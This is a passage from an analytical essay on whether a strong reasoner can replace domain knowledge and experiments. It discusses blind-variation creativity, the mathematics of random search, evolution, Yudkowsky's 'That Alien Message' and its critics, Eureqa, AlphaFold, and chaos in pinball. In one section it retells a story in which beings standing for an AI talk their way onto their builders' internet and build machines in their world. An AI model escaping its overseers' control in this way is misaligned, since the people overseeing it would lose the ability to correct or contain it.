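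For that purpose, Simonton also gives too little attention to the knowledge that keeps experts from considering ideas that will fail. No modern chemist would consider explaining a reaction with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. Simonton calls this kind of sightedness trivial, since nobody would describe the excluded ideas as creative. But ruling out bad candidates cut the trillion glaze recipes to a million.

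Simonton asks in his slides what proportion of unsighted ideas turn out to be good, and whether it varies between people and domains. The formulas don't answer this. A searcher hardly needs to know anything if one idea in five is good, but if only one in a trillion is, blind search is hopeless unless trials take almost no time or resources, or a failed trial gives some hint about what to try next.

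### Objections to the theory

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in 1998 that creative ideas are directed from the start, and a year later called the theory closer to a conventional religious faith than to science. Simonton replies that critics who call creative ideas "sighted" or "guided" usually don't define those terms, and that blindness is a matter of degree. He also denies that the theory leaves out people's intentions, since someone who has to work through a long series of failures needs more determination than someone who knows the answer. He says the theory accepts that expertise is important, and describes what people have to do when their expertise isn't enough.

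Simonton lists Subrata Dasgupta among the researchers who rejected the comparison with Darwinian evolution. Simonton largely concedes this point and blames himself, because he, not Campbell, called the theory Darwinian and treated "blind" as if it meant "random". Campbell's 1960 article doesn't cite Darwin, and the philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar idea in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Bain wrote that inventors should "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

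Gabora (2015), in *Probing the mind behind the (literal and figurative) lightbulb*, argues that this concession seriously weakens the theory. Without its link to Darwin, "blindness" no longer distinguishes it from other theories of creativity, and it has no scientific framework from which to derive hypotheses. She also doubts that ideas are separate items that can be counted and sorted. In her view, a creator has a single conception that gradually becomes clearer, and the sketches and prototypes are outward signs of it. An inventor can go back to a discarded design, but not to how she understood the task before she made it. An apparently useless idea may also be a necessary step towards a useful one.

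Simonton answers that the theory is meant to be general and covers any process that produces ideas of unknown value, including analogy, daydreaming and systematic search. He thinks it still makes predictions that could fail. Blind searchers should produce many useless variants, the quality of successive variants should rise and fall irregularly, and creators should sometimes return to an earlier version. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both the useless variants and the returns to earlier versions. Simonton would accept that the theory is false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best idea first. He grants that individual cases only illustrate the theory, and that a proper test would need a large, representative sample.

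Gabora's point about useful failures matters most for whether intelligence can substitute for domain understanding. Unlike failed trials of the 40-choice recipe, real tiles help the potter decide what to try next. If a glaze runs off the pot, she knows that it melted too easily, and her next recipe is less blind than the last. Simonton treats this as an exception and doesn't count attempts as independent blind variations when each one corrects the error in the one before. If most human exploration works this way, his theory describes only the parts where people have no earlier error to learn from.

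### How much does blindness cost?

Cziko compares searches that differ in how much a failure reveals. A thief guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card learns nothing useful from a wrong guess. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser can learn from each result, because the yield rises up to some amount and then falls. If more fertiliser helped last year, she can add a little more this year. A doctor adjusting a drug may face something in between. If a low dose works fairly well, a medium dose hardly works and a high dose works best, small adjustments from the low dose will never reach the high one, so the doctor can find it only by making a blind jump.

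Evolution depends mostly on searches like the farmer's. Wentworth, who argued that people plan by relaxing constraints, uses the eye to show why. An animal without eyes could mutate in hundreds of thousands of ways, and so could each of its descendants. If mutations accumulated at random, they would never add up to an eye, even if the intermediate stages did no harm. But a patch of light-sensitive cells is slightly useful, so later generations build on that change rather than on one of the many others.

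The farmer has only about two directions to consider. Wentworth asks what happens when there are many, using a tilted plane in n dimensions where one direction leads downhill and the other n−1 are flat. A searcher who can't tell them apart and takes a step in each wastes (n−1)/n of the effort, which is half in two dimensions and 99.9% in a thousand. A bacterium can find food by swimming in random directions and continuing when the smell gets stronger, because it has only three dimensions to search. An engineer who altered a bridge at random might change hundreds of struts before reaching the one that keeps breaking, while someone who can see which strut breaks would start with it.

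Some of Wentworth's readers thought he had exaggerated the waste. One pointed out that the searcher could change everything a little at once. In n dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves about 1/√n in the downhill direction, so in a thousand dimensions about 3% of the effort is useful, instead of 0.1%. Another observed that half of all small random steps go downhill, however many dimensions there are. Wentworth replied that the number of downhill steps doesn't matter if each achieves almost nothing. He accepted the 1/√n figure, but only where the effort of a test depends on the distance moved, as it does for a swimming bacterium. Testing a bridge takes the same effort whether the change is large or small. The variables may also have no common scale, so that one "unit" is a huge change in one and a negligible change in another. He suspected that the right treatment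 involved the curvature of the landscape, but he didn't work it out.

### Why random changes follow the slope

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, does the calculation in terms of curvature. N adjustable numbers, or parameters, describe a candidate, and its loss measures how bad it is. In the simplest version of his procedure, a computer copies the candidate, adds a small random amount to every parameter, and keeps the copy if its loss is no higher. He compares this with gradient descent, which calculates the direction that reduces the loss fastest and takes a step that way.

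On average, the random procedure goes the same way:

1. Every random change has a part that points along the slope and a part that points sideways.
2. If the change is small, only the part along the slope affects the loss. Walking sideways across a hillside doesn't alter a walker's height.
3. The procedure therefore keeps the changes that lead downhill, about half of them, regardless of where they go sideways.
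4. The sideways parts point in every direction equally often, so over many trials they cancel out. The parts along the slope don't, because the procedure has thrown away the uphill ones.

If σ is the typical change in each parameter, the average movement per trial is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, straight down the slope, even though the procedure never calculates the slope.

The sideways movements cancel out, but they still raise the loss because landscapes curve. On the side of a bowl, a sideways step leads slightly uphill. If g is the steepness of the slope and Σλ is the sum of the curvatures in all N directions, each trial lowers the loss by an average of about σg/√(2π) − σ²Σλ/4. Larger changes (a larger σ) increase the first term, but they increase the second one faster. With the best σ, the loss falls by g²/(2πΣλ) per trial.

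Gradient descent has no sideways movement to pay for. Its steps can be as long as the most sharply curved direction allows, and each one lowers the loss by about g²/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature. Dividing one rate by the other gives the slowdown from searching blindly:

slowdown ≈ 2π × Σλ / λmax

If all the curvatures are equal, Σλ/λmax is N. If a few directions curve sharply and the rest are nearly flat, the ratio can be much smaller than N. The table shows the formula's results for landscapes where the kth largest curvature is proportional to k^(−a), for several values of a.

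| How curvature falls | Slowdown, a million parameters | Slowdown, a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| a = 0.8 | 470 | 2,000 |
| a = 1 | 90 | 134 |
| a = 1.3 | 24 | 25 |

For the even landscape, an exact calculation gives a slightly smaller slowdown, about 4.9 million for a million parameters. Whitelam cites measurements that put neural networks between a = 0.8 and a = 1.3. In the last row, having a thousand times as many parameters makes almost no difference, because random movement in the nearly flat directions does no harm. This may help explain how other researchers have trained networks of up to a billion parameters by random mutation and related methods, though the usual estimates implied this was impossible.

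The formula also explains both figures in the dispute among Wentworth's readers. On an even landscape, only about 1/√n of a random step's length points downhill, and curvature limits the step's useful length to about 1/√n of a gradient-descent step. Together, these give each trial about 1/n of the progress of a gradient-descent step, so Wentworth's figure is right when the landscape is even and each trial takes a fixed amount of effort. He may have been wrong to treat an even landscape as typical.

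Whitelam's result assumes a smooth landscape and small mutations. The slowdown formula also assumes that the landscape near the search is a fixed bowl, curving upwards in every direction. The landscapes of real neural networks need not have this form, and Whitelam calls the argument a plausible estimate for them, not a proof. His simulations on artificial bowls agree with the argument over a wide range of sizes, but those bowls meet his assumptions by construction. The formula also assumes that the random searcher uses the best possible value of σ. That value depends on the steepness and the total curvature, so the search needs some way to tune σ.

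The comparison with gradient descent also favors blind search. Gradient descent uses only the local slope and can be very slow when the landscape is uneven. On a perfect bowl, a method that knows the curvature in every direction can reach the bottom in one step. A slowdown of 24 therefore means that blind search is not much worse than following the local slope, but blind search could be more than 24 times slower than a method that understands the landscape.

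Larger populations bring diminishing returns. If a parent has a thousand offspring and only the best one survives, each generation makes about eight times as much progress as it would with a single offspring, but it takes a thousand times as many tests. This is worthwhile when the tests happen at the same time and need no extra resources, as they do for bacteria in a pond. A potter with one kiln, who has to run the tests one after another, would progress much faster by testing one variation per generation.

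### What evolution had that a newcomer may lack

Blind search can therefore succeed in a space with very many dimensions, provided that trials show which way is better. Evolution tests every variant in the real environment. So it is evidence that the mathematician could succeed in the experimenter's version of the question, in which he has a kiln, but it isn't evidence that he could in the closed-room version.

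The amount of searching matters too. Life has had more than three billion years, with vast numbers of organisms tested at once and no deadline. It also had no particular target, since anything that reproduces counts as a success. A potter who needs a food-safe blue glaze has far fewer ways to succeed. The fact that evolution produced people doesn't show how reliable it is, because they could only ask the question on a planet where it had.

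Evolution also stopped being a search without knowledge long ago. Mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, but their effects depend on how the body develops, which past selection has shaped. In 1998, Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued that certain features of cells and embryos increase a lineage's evolvability, its capacity to produce useful variation. For example, one mutation can produce a working limb of a new length because blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen, and nerve cells grow in excess and survive where they make useful connections. If the bones, nerves and vessels each needed a separate, coordinated mutation, longer limbs would hardly ever appear.

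In terms of the 40-choice recipe, development already sorts the choices into groups that adjust to one another. Modern organisms inherit this grouping, which the newcomer had to work out.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry took the idea further in 2016, arguing that evolution can learn in much the same sense as a neural network does. Selection changes how strongly genes regulate one another, much as training changes the connections in a network. If two traits have repeatedly been useful together, selection can strengthen the link between them, so that later mutations tend to change both at once. A lineage can therefore store regularities from past environments and produce variants that suit a new environment of a similar kind. It can do this without foresight, for the same reason that a network trained on old photographs can recognise what is in a new one. If the new environment has nothing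 in common with the old ones, the stored regularities may be useless or misleading.

Biologists disagree about how much of this evolvability was selected for its own sake and how much is a side effect of selection for bodies that develop reliably. Either way, present-day evolution is a poor example of success without domain knowledge. The process that generates new limbs contains a good deal of information about which ones are viable, even though no organism understands limbs as an anatomist does. The history does show that a search can start without such information and accumulate it, given enough tests. This supports Campbell's claim about origins, and it also shows that the search became more efficient as knowledge built up.

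### If evolution could do it, why not a reasoner?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, draws the opposite lesson from evolution. He describes it as an optimiser, a process that reliably reaches outcomes that would be extremely rare by chance, but a very slow and stupid one. In a 2007 essay he cited standard figures from population genetics. A mutation that increases an organism's expected offspring by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and is otherwise lost to bad luck. If it spreads in a population of 100,000, it takes an average of 768 generations, or about 19,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

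A person can adopt a better glaze the day after hearing about it. People can also look ahead, so they can make two changes that are useful only together, or give up an approach that works now for one that will work better later. Yudkowsky argues that if a process with none of these abilities could produce the human brain, an intelligent designer should be able to do far better, and that human technology already shows this to some extent. On this view, evolution's achievements show how much even a very poor search process can do, and its pace has no bearing on what a good one could do.

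The argument is persuasive about speed. Whitelam's procedure always keeps the better candidate, whereas natural selection usually loses a good mutation by chance, so there is plenty of room to improve on evolution even without reasoning. But the argument doesn't separate intelligence from knowledge. The engineers who outpaced evolution had inherited the results of many earlier people's trials, and they tested what they built. They succeeded through ability, knowledge and feedback together, so comparing them with evolution can't show how they would have done with ability alone.

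Intelligent, well-informed people have sometimes chosen blind search. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for directed evolution, a method of improving enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Chemists mutate the gene for an enzyme at random, test the variants, and repeat the process with the best ones. They chose this method because the tests were cheap and because, although they knew a great deal of chemistry, they couldn't predict well enough which mutations would help. Prediction has since improved. David Baker shared the 2024 prize for designing new proteins by computer, with methods that draw on what scientists have learned about protein structure. Designers can now start from far better candidates than random mutation would supply, although they still make the proteins and test them.

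## How much can a strong reasoner infer from a few observations?

Protein designers can skip many trials because earlier experiments already contain much of the information they need. If people underuse other data in the same way, a strong reasoner could learn a lot from a few observations. The mathematician might then see in ten test tiles what the potter has missed for twenty years. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that people leave almost all of their evidence unused.

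### A message in the stars

The essay's argument takes the form of a story set on an alternative Earth, where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. When the flickering stops about seven weeks later, astronomers have a sequence of 4,194,304 flickers and don't know what it means.

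The sequence falls into groups of 32 and nearly repeats itself every 512 groups, so the analysts arrange it in a grid 512 columns wide. Each group resembles its neighbours in the same row more than those above and below it, which a simple flat picture wouldn't explain. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and it fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects but none of the leading automaton theories. Physicists write equations for the movements and revise them when a third grid reveals accelerations. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expected.

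The grids are frames of a video. Slow-thinking aliens are running the humans' universe on a computer and trying to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its builders. Once the aliens explain how to reply, the humans need only three alien days to talk their way onto the aliens' internet and build machines in the aliens' world.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He then makes the much-debated claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have invented general relativity (Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time) as a hypothesis. The theory might rank below Newton's mechanics but would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

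This claim is more plausible than it sounds, because inventing a theory doesn't require data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces some sixty years before Einstein used it. The laws of physics are also fairly short, so a mind that worked through theories from shortest to longest would eventually reach general relativity, even without any observations.

One early reader objected that the humans in the story don't start from nothing, because a lifetime of rich experience has already shaped their minds. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection in the essay. He thinks that mathematicians who had never seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface would still have invented projections. Nobody can check this, since every mathematician so far has grown up in three dimensions. The humans also don't rely on the first grid alone. They test their theories against later grids,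 and once they are online they read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories.

### The limit that evidence sets

Suppose one of the potter's tiles has cracked, and she suspects either too little silica or too thick a coat. If too little silica cracks 80% of such tiles and too thick a coat cracks 20%, the crack makes the silica theory four times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before. The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

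odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | theory 1) / P(evidence | theory 2)

Statisticians call the last factor the likelihood ratio. If both faults crack 80% of tiles, the ratio is 1 and the crack doesn't change the odds, however long anyone thinks about it. More thought helps only if the reasoner has overlooked something: a third theory, a mistake in working out a theory's predictions, or another feature of the tile, such as the direction of the cracks.

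Yudkowsky accepts this limit. In his version, one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He argues that the limit is extremely generous, since the four million bits of the first grid could in principle single out one theory from 2^4,194,304.

Falling short of the limit matters less if data are plentiful. A reasoner who discards half the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs 30 observations to narrow a billion hypotheses down to one. A reasoner who discards a quarter each time needs 72. The weaker reasoner can therefore make up the difference with 2.4 times as much data, provided new observations keep distinguishing between the remaining hypotheses. If they stop, neither reasoner makes progress.

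### Three frames of an apple

An apple falling with constant acceleration has only three unknowns: its starting position, starting speed and acceleration. Three positions at known times are enough to calculate all three. If a webcam takes 30 frames a second and someone drops the apple at the first frame, it will have fallen about 0.5 cm by the second and 2.2 cm by the third. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so three frames are enough to calculate the acceleration if it is constant, but not to test whether it is. A fourth frame would allow that test, because at constant acceleration the apple should have fallen 4.9 cm by then.

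Distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's is much harder. Over a fall of height h, relativity changes the predicted motion by a fraction of about gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For one metre this is about 10^−16, which shifts the apple by less than a tenth of the width of a proton. Suppose the webcam can locate the apple to within a millimetre, with independent errors in each frame, and everything else about the scene is known. Shifting the odds between the theories by a factor of three would still take about 2 × 10^26 frames, or 2 × 10^17 years of video.

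The likelihood ratio between general relativity and Newton's theory is therefore practically 1 for three frames of video, so the frames barely change how probable one theory is relative to the other. Yudkowsky's claim may still be literally true, but only if the reasoner already took general relativity seriously.

With the simplicity prior, the initial odds between general relativity and Newton's theory depend on how much longer the shortest description of general relativity is. If it is ten bits longer, general relativity starts about a thousand to one behind, and a reasoner with plenty of computing power might well call that "under consideration". If it is a thousand bits longer, the odds against it are about 10^301 to one. Nobody knows the actual difference in length, which depends partly on the language used for the descriptions.

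### What the picture contains

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim in detail, interpreting it more strongly than Yudkowsky stated it. In this interpretation, the superintelligence would think Newtonian gravity probable after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after a single frame of an apple and one of grass. Because random typing might also produce the equations, titotal tests whether the frames supply knowledge that somebody could use.

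titotal grants that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. Later frames add less and less. The twenty-first shows hardly anything that the first twenty didn't, just as a better camera doesn't help when the lens cap is on.

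A video of falling apples might even count against Newton's theory that masses attract one another, because two apples fall side by side without visibly drawing together. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple by roughly a nanometre (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip that doesn't affect the argument). A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

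The downward acceleration is visible, but it has many possible causes. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. The webcam also couldn't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity changes by only about one part in three million over one metre near the Earth's surface. Grass is just as hard to interpret, because its shape depends on its density and internal structure, which the picture doesn't show.

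The spaceship explanation slightly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein's route to general relativity started when he realized that nobody inside a closed box could tell gravity from steady acceleration. A reasoner who listed titotal's rival explanations would already have that idea, and might ask why gravity and acceleration look alike. But to establish the theory, astronomers needed the orbit of Mercury, which drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

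titotal's readers defended parts of the claim. One argued that it is wrong to treat Newton's theory as the default. The basic equation of general relativity is short, and to a mind at home in curved geometry it might be about as simple as Newton's. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate, and the reader replied that ease of simulation isn't the same thing as simplicity. They largely agreed that general relativity is a natural idea for someone who already has strong evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. Einstein had that evidence, but a reasoner with three frames wouldn't. The same reader declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

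Others thought that titotal should have focused on the light in the picture rather than the apple's fall. An apple shows shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend light, and a camera lens bends different colours by different amounts. A reasoner might work out the laws of electromagnetism from these effects, and then relativity. But an ordinary camera doesn't record a spectrum. It adds up the light that passes through red, green and blue filters, and the reasoner doesn't know what those filters let through. The reader who had suggested using the apple's spectrum agreed that recovering a spectrum from three totals seems hard.

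The most interesting reply is that somebody made the picture. Most conceivable laws of physics presumably don't lead to apples, let alone to beings who build cameras and show the results to an AI, so a reasoner could give more weight to laws that do. titotal had anticipated this reply. Both pictures in the article were computer graphics, and the programs behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The reply still works in principle, because a simulated apple needs a programmer who lives under real physical laws. But to use it, the reasoner would have to work out which laws produce intelligent life, and nobody knows how much computing that would take.

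In another exchange, one reader guessed that the equations of modern physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few images can hold megabytes. A second pointed out that the equations don't produce an image by themselves. A complete explanation also has to include a planet with apples on it and a camera at a certain spot, and describing these takes much more space than the laws. A reasoner who prefers the shortest overall explanation might choose the wrong laws because they make the rest of the explanation shorter.

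titotal concludes that a superintelligence could discover the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same observations, but not without observations that suit the question. On what three frames can establish, the arithmetic supports titotal. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim about which theories a reasoner would think of.

### A programmer and an unknown file

In a separate discussion a year earlier, one commenter had argued that getting the laws of physics from a single frame might be barely superhuman. A clever programmer with a fast computer and unlimited patience, the commenter thought, could manage the first steps without knowing what the file was:

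1. A file of 1,572,864 bytes nearly repeats every 3 bytes, and again every 1,024 triplets. It might therefore be a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells, with three numbers in each.
2. The three numbers tend to rise and fall together, and cells close to each other have similar values. The numbers probably measure related things.
3. Some short program might produce a similar grid. One candidate is a ray tracer, which works out how shapes in three-dimensional space look from a single point. Writing one takes geometry but no physics.
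4. Two spheres and two planes already give a rough apple, sun, lawn and sky. The programmer adjusts them until the match stops improving, then studies the remaining errors for further patterns.

The sharpest criticism was that the inference depends mostly on human knowledge. People invented ray tracers after they had learned how light behaves. A compact ray tracer takes about 64 bytes, but if every atom in the universe tested a program each nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they could test all programs of only about 44 bytes. The commenter replied that nobody would search that way, and that a patient mathematician would try a million natural ideas about what a grid could represent, surely including a view of a three-dimensional space. That may be so, but a newcomer's sense of which ideas are natural comes from education.

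An engineer in the same discussion objected that most image files are compressed and look nothing like a grid, and that even when a file's structure is obvious, the meaning of its data may not be. Four bytes of a machine's log might be a whole number, a decimal or two separate readings. If they come from a temperature sensor, converting them to degrees requires a calibration table that isn't in the file. The commenter accepted that nobody could decode some files, and claimed only to be able to find enough structure in an ordinary one to compress it better than standard tools do. This could be enough to predict the next frame, since prediction doesn't require knowing that the three numbers stand for red, green and blue. But somebody who wants to act on the world has to know what the numbers refer to.

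### Who chose the variables?

One of the first readers of Yudkowsky's story asked for a proof of concept, and a year later a program called Eureqa seemed to provide one. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University had written it to find physical laws in measurements of moving objects. Their hardest case was a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. According to Science News' *Software Scientist*, they recorded the pendulum's swings with a motion-tracking camera and gave Eureqa the measured angles and velocities. The program tried equations, kept the ones that scored best, and altered and recombined them.

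Physics World reported that Schmidt and Lipson's program found the energy laws of each system from positions and velocities, and found Newton's second law when it was also given accelerations. Each time, it produced about ten candidate equations of differing complexity, and a scientist chose among them. Schmidt and Lipson wrote in their 2009 paper that the program found the laws "without any prior knowledge about physics".

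In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, SforSingularity (2009) offered the program as the proof of concept. Commenter Silas Barta objected that the program's makers had done most of the thinking. They had reduced the motion to a few angles and velocities, chosen heavy pendulums, which air resistance barely affects, and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Barta compared this with giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then being surprised when it finds the last one.

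Yudkowsky had reason to welcome the result, but he sided with Barta. He said it didn't support his claim about superintelligence and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". SforSingularity answered that a person with the same numbers would still have taken years to find the equations. That is a fair defence of the program's speed, but it doesn't show that the program started without domain knowledge.

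The scoring rule may have contained physics as well. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, showed that the rule for complex systems, as they read it in the published description, gives every equation the same score and so couldn't have guided the search. They inferred that the program had really used a related rule. For a position x with velocity v, it would favour any formula f that satisfies

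(rate of change of v) × ∂f/∂v + v × ∂f/∂x = 0

Hillar and Sommer point out that this follows from Hamilton's equations, a general statement of the laws of motion, and that changing a sign gives a form of Newton's second law. Their reconstruction of what the program did would also explain why it found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian, the difference between its kinetic and potential energy. The objection is weaker for a single pendulum, where the condition requires only that f stay constant. With linked parts it requires more, because it singles out one position and its velocity and ignores everything else. *Science* rejected their comment, and their reconstruction remains an inference, but Barta's point about the variables doesn't depend on it.

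Lipson's group later worked on that part of the problem. Slashdot's *Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics* describes a program that estimates from raw video how many variables it needs to describe the motion. It returned eight for an inflatable figure dancing outside a car lot, eight for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. A machine can therefore do some of the work that people did for Eureqa. But knowing the number of variables doesn't provide a law relating them, and a further question was whether the program would choose the same variables each time it restarted. Lipson said he had always wondered whether intelligent aliens would have discovered the same laws of physics as people have.

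### The best case: AlphaFold

The strongest evidence that existing data can hold much unused information comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s indicated that, for many proteins, the amino acid sequence is enough to determine the shape. But for the next fifty years, nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. Biologists had to determine shapes by experiment, which could take months or years per protein.

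In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures that laboratories had recently worked out but the organisers had withheld. Its typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly three for the next best method.

Much of the information AlphaFold used came from comparing related proteins across species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Over millions of years such pairs tend to change together, so two amino acids that vary together in the sequences are probably close together in the folded shape. Biologists had been collecting these sequences for decades, mostly for other reasons. Some had already used the correlations to predict which parts touch, but AlphaFold got far more information out of them.

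AlphaFold's success supports Yudkowsky's view that people waste most of their evidence, but it required far more than a few observations. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 experimentally determined structures, the product of half a century of laboratory work, along with large databases of sequences with unknown structures. Its designers also built in knowledge of the domain, such as the geometry of a protein chain and the usefulness of comparing related sequences. Even so, its accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences, because it has too few to compare. The usual remedy is to find more sequences or determine the protein's shape in a laboratory.

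## When does exploration need contact with the world?

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, by AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis, argues that exploration does not always have to return to the laboratory and that thought can sometimes replace trying things out, contrary to what many people think.

Ruthenis begins with heuristics. A heuristic identifies an action that is likely to work in a certain environment for someone with a certain goal. To derive one, a reasoner needs to know the environment and the goal. People who insist on practice think the reasoner also needs the results of trying various actions, but Ruthenis doesn't see what those would add. The best heuristic, he argues, is some function of the environment and the goal, and anyone with a full description of the environment can already work out how each trial would end.

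Ruthenis gives the example of tic-tac-toe. Someone who had forgotten the game and heard the rules again would see, without having to lose a few games first, that the centre square is a good opening because it keeps the most options open. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge on two. Ruthenis thinks practice seems indispensable because it is usually the easiest way to find out what an environment is like, and because trained intuition is faster than deliberate reasoning. He adds that people have had some success in domains where failure is lethal, so they can't have learned by trial and error there.

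The obvious objection is that an explorer lacks E. One of Ruthenis's readers called the essay a strawman, arguing that people who stress experience accept that theory is useful and claim only that it has to be tested against reality at some point. The reader also noted that the essay gives no example of a major engineering breakthrough made without practical trials.

Ruthenis conceded that he should have discussed environments whose structure is hidden, but argued that the evidence needn't come from the task itself. In his example, engineers could build a rocket that works first time without testing full-sized prototypes, by learning the relevant physics from small experiments, including many that have nothing to do with rockets. Engineers don't work this way, he said, because it would usually cost far more.

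This is a good reply, but it means abandoning the idea that exploration can happen in a closed room. Somebody still has to do the small experiments, or have done them already, as with a generalist who arrives knowing about combustion and metals. The remaining disagreement is about how much contact an explorer needs, and what kind. That depends on why the contact is necessary, and there are at least five reasons it might be.

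### Facts that exist in one place

Another reader asked Ruthenis to imagine an old pinball table with worn bumpers and an uneven surface. The reader argued that even an "infinite superintelligence" given only a photograph of the table couldn't play at an expert level on its first attempt. The superintelligence couldn't learn where this particular table is worn from the laws of motion or from any book.

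titotal, who examined the three frames of the falling apple, gives a similar example. Suppose an AI chats with an employee for a week and wants to guess a password. It could probably work out the employee's age and native language. But if the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a stranger named the cat, the conversation contains next to nothing about it.

A strong reasoner can still need far fewer trials. The reader who proposed the worn table agreed that mastering it would not require the thousands of games a human player needs. Filming the ball as it rolled over the surface from several directions and hit the bumpers at several speeds would be enough. Suppose there are 50 spots, each equally likely to be worn or sound. A player who learns only whether a game went well or badly gets at most one bit per game, and so needs at least 50 games. If a camera can follow the ball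 over ten spots in one roll, five well-aimed rolls could reveal the condition of all 50.

Ruthenis replied that using sensors on the table isn't practical experience, so the example supports him. He also thought that the laws of physics differ from a worn table because everything in the world carries evidence about them, and he cited AlphaFold as proof that people hadn't used all the evidence they had. The first point is mostly about words, since both sides accept that somebody has to measure the table. But the distinction matters for a newcomer, because a pinball champion who has never seen this table lacks the same 50 facts. Where local facts are the main obstacle, domain experience therefore helps less than usual, and skill in designing measurements helps more.

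### Errors that grow

Measuring the table doesn't make the ball predictable for long. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a simplified game in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart. His calculation, published by the research group AI Impacts, follows two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

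1. Because the disk is curved, the balls strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R, where R is the radius of the disk.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so after the bounce their directions differ by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, that is 5d.

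An error of one micrometre grows fivefold with each bounce, so it reaches 1.6 cm after six. Two balls that start an atom's width apart are 2.4 cm apart after twelve bounces, so one could hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it. Measuring the ball's position ten thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about six bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out forecasting much further, however clever the forecaster is.

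Heninger concludes that chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, limits skill. He says some people are still very good at pinball because they avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it.

A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that this concession refutes the conclusion, because a player who can steer doesn't need a long forecast. Fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fairly simple controllers hold it in place because they react quickly. In Heninger's game, someone who could measure the ball's position to the nearest micrometre and nudge it back on course after every bounce would keep the error from ever growing much beyond five micrometres.

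The reader is right about skill, but fast control is a form of contact with the world because the controller has to measure the ball at every bounce. In this kind of system, it has to keep measuring even after it has learned the rules. Thought can reduce how often measurements are needed by identifying the predictable parts of the system, such as the ramp, and staying in them.

When a critic pointed out that measurements are never perfectly precise, Ruthenis answered that if a technology needs more precision than the world allows, trial and error won't produce it either. That is true of a machine that has to be right in advance, but not of one that corrects itself as it goes. A designer might plan a self-correcting machine entirely on paper, but it would still need sensors to make its corrections.

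### Cheaper to build than to simulate

Ruthenis's toy model also assumes that anyone who knows the environment can work out what follows from it. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary materials for about a century, but they still can't solve it exactly for most materials. titotal, who works on such calculations, gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. The band gap determines, among other things, the colour of an LED.

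Electrons are hard to simulate because each one affects every other. If a computer divides space into K points in each direction, describing N electrons takes about K^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom in a salt crystal have 28 electrons between them, so even a coarse grid of ten points in each direction would take about 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

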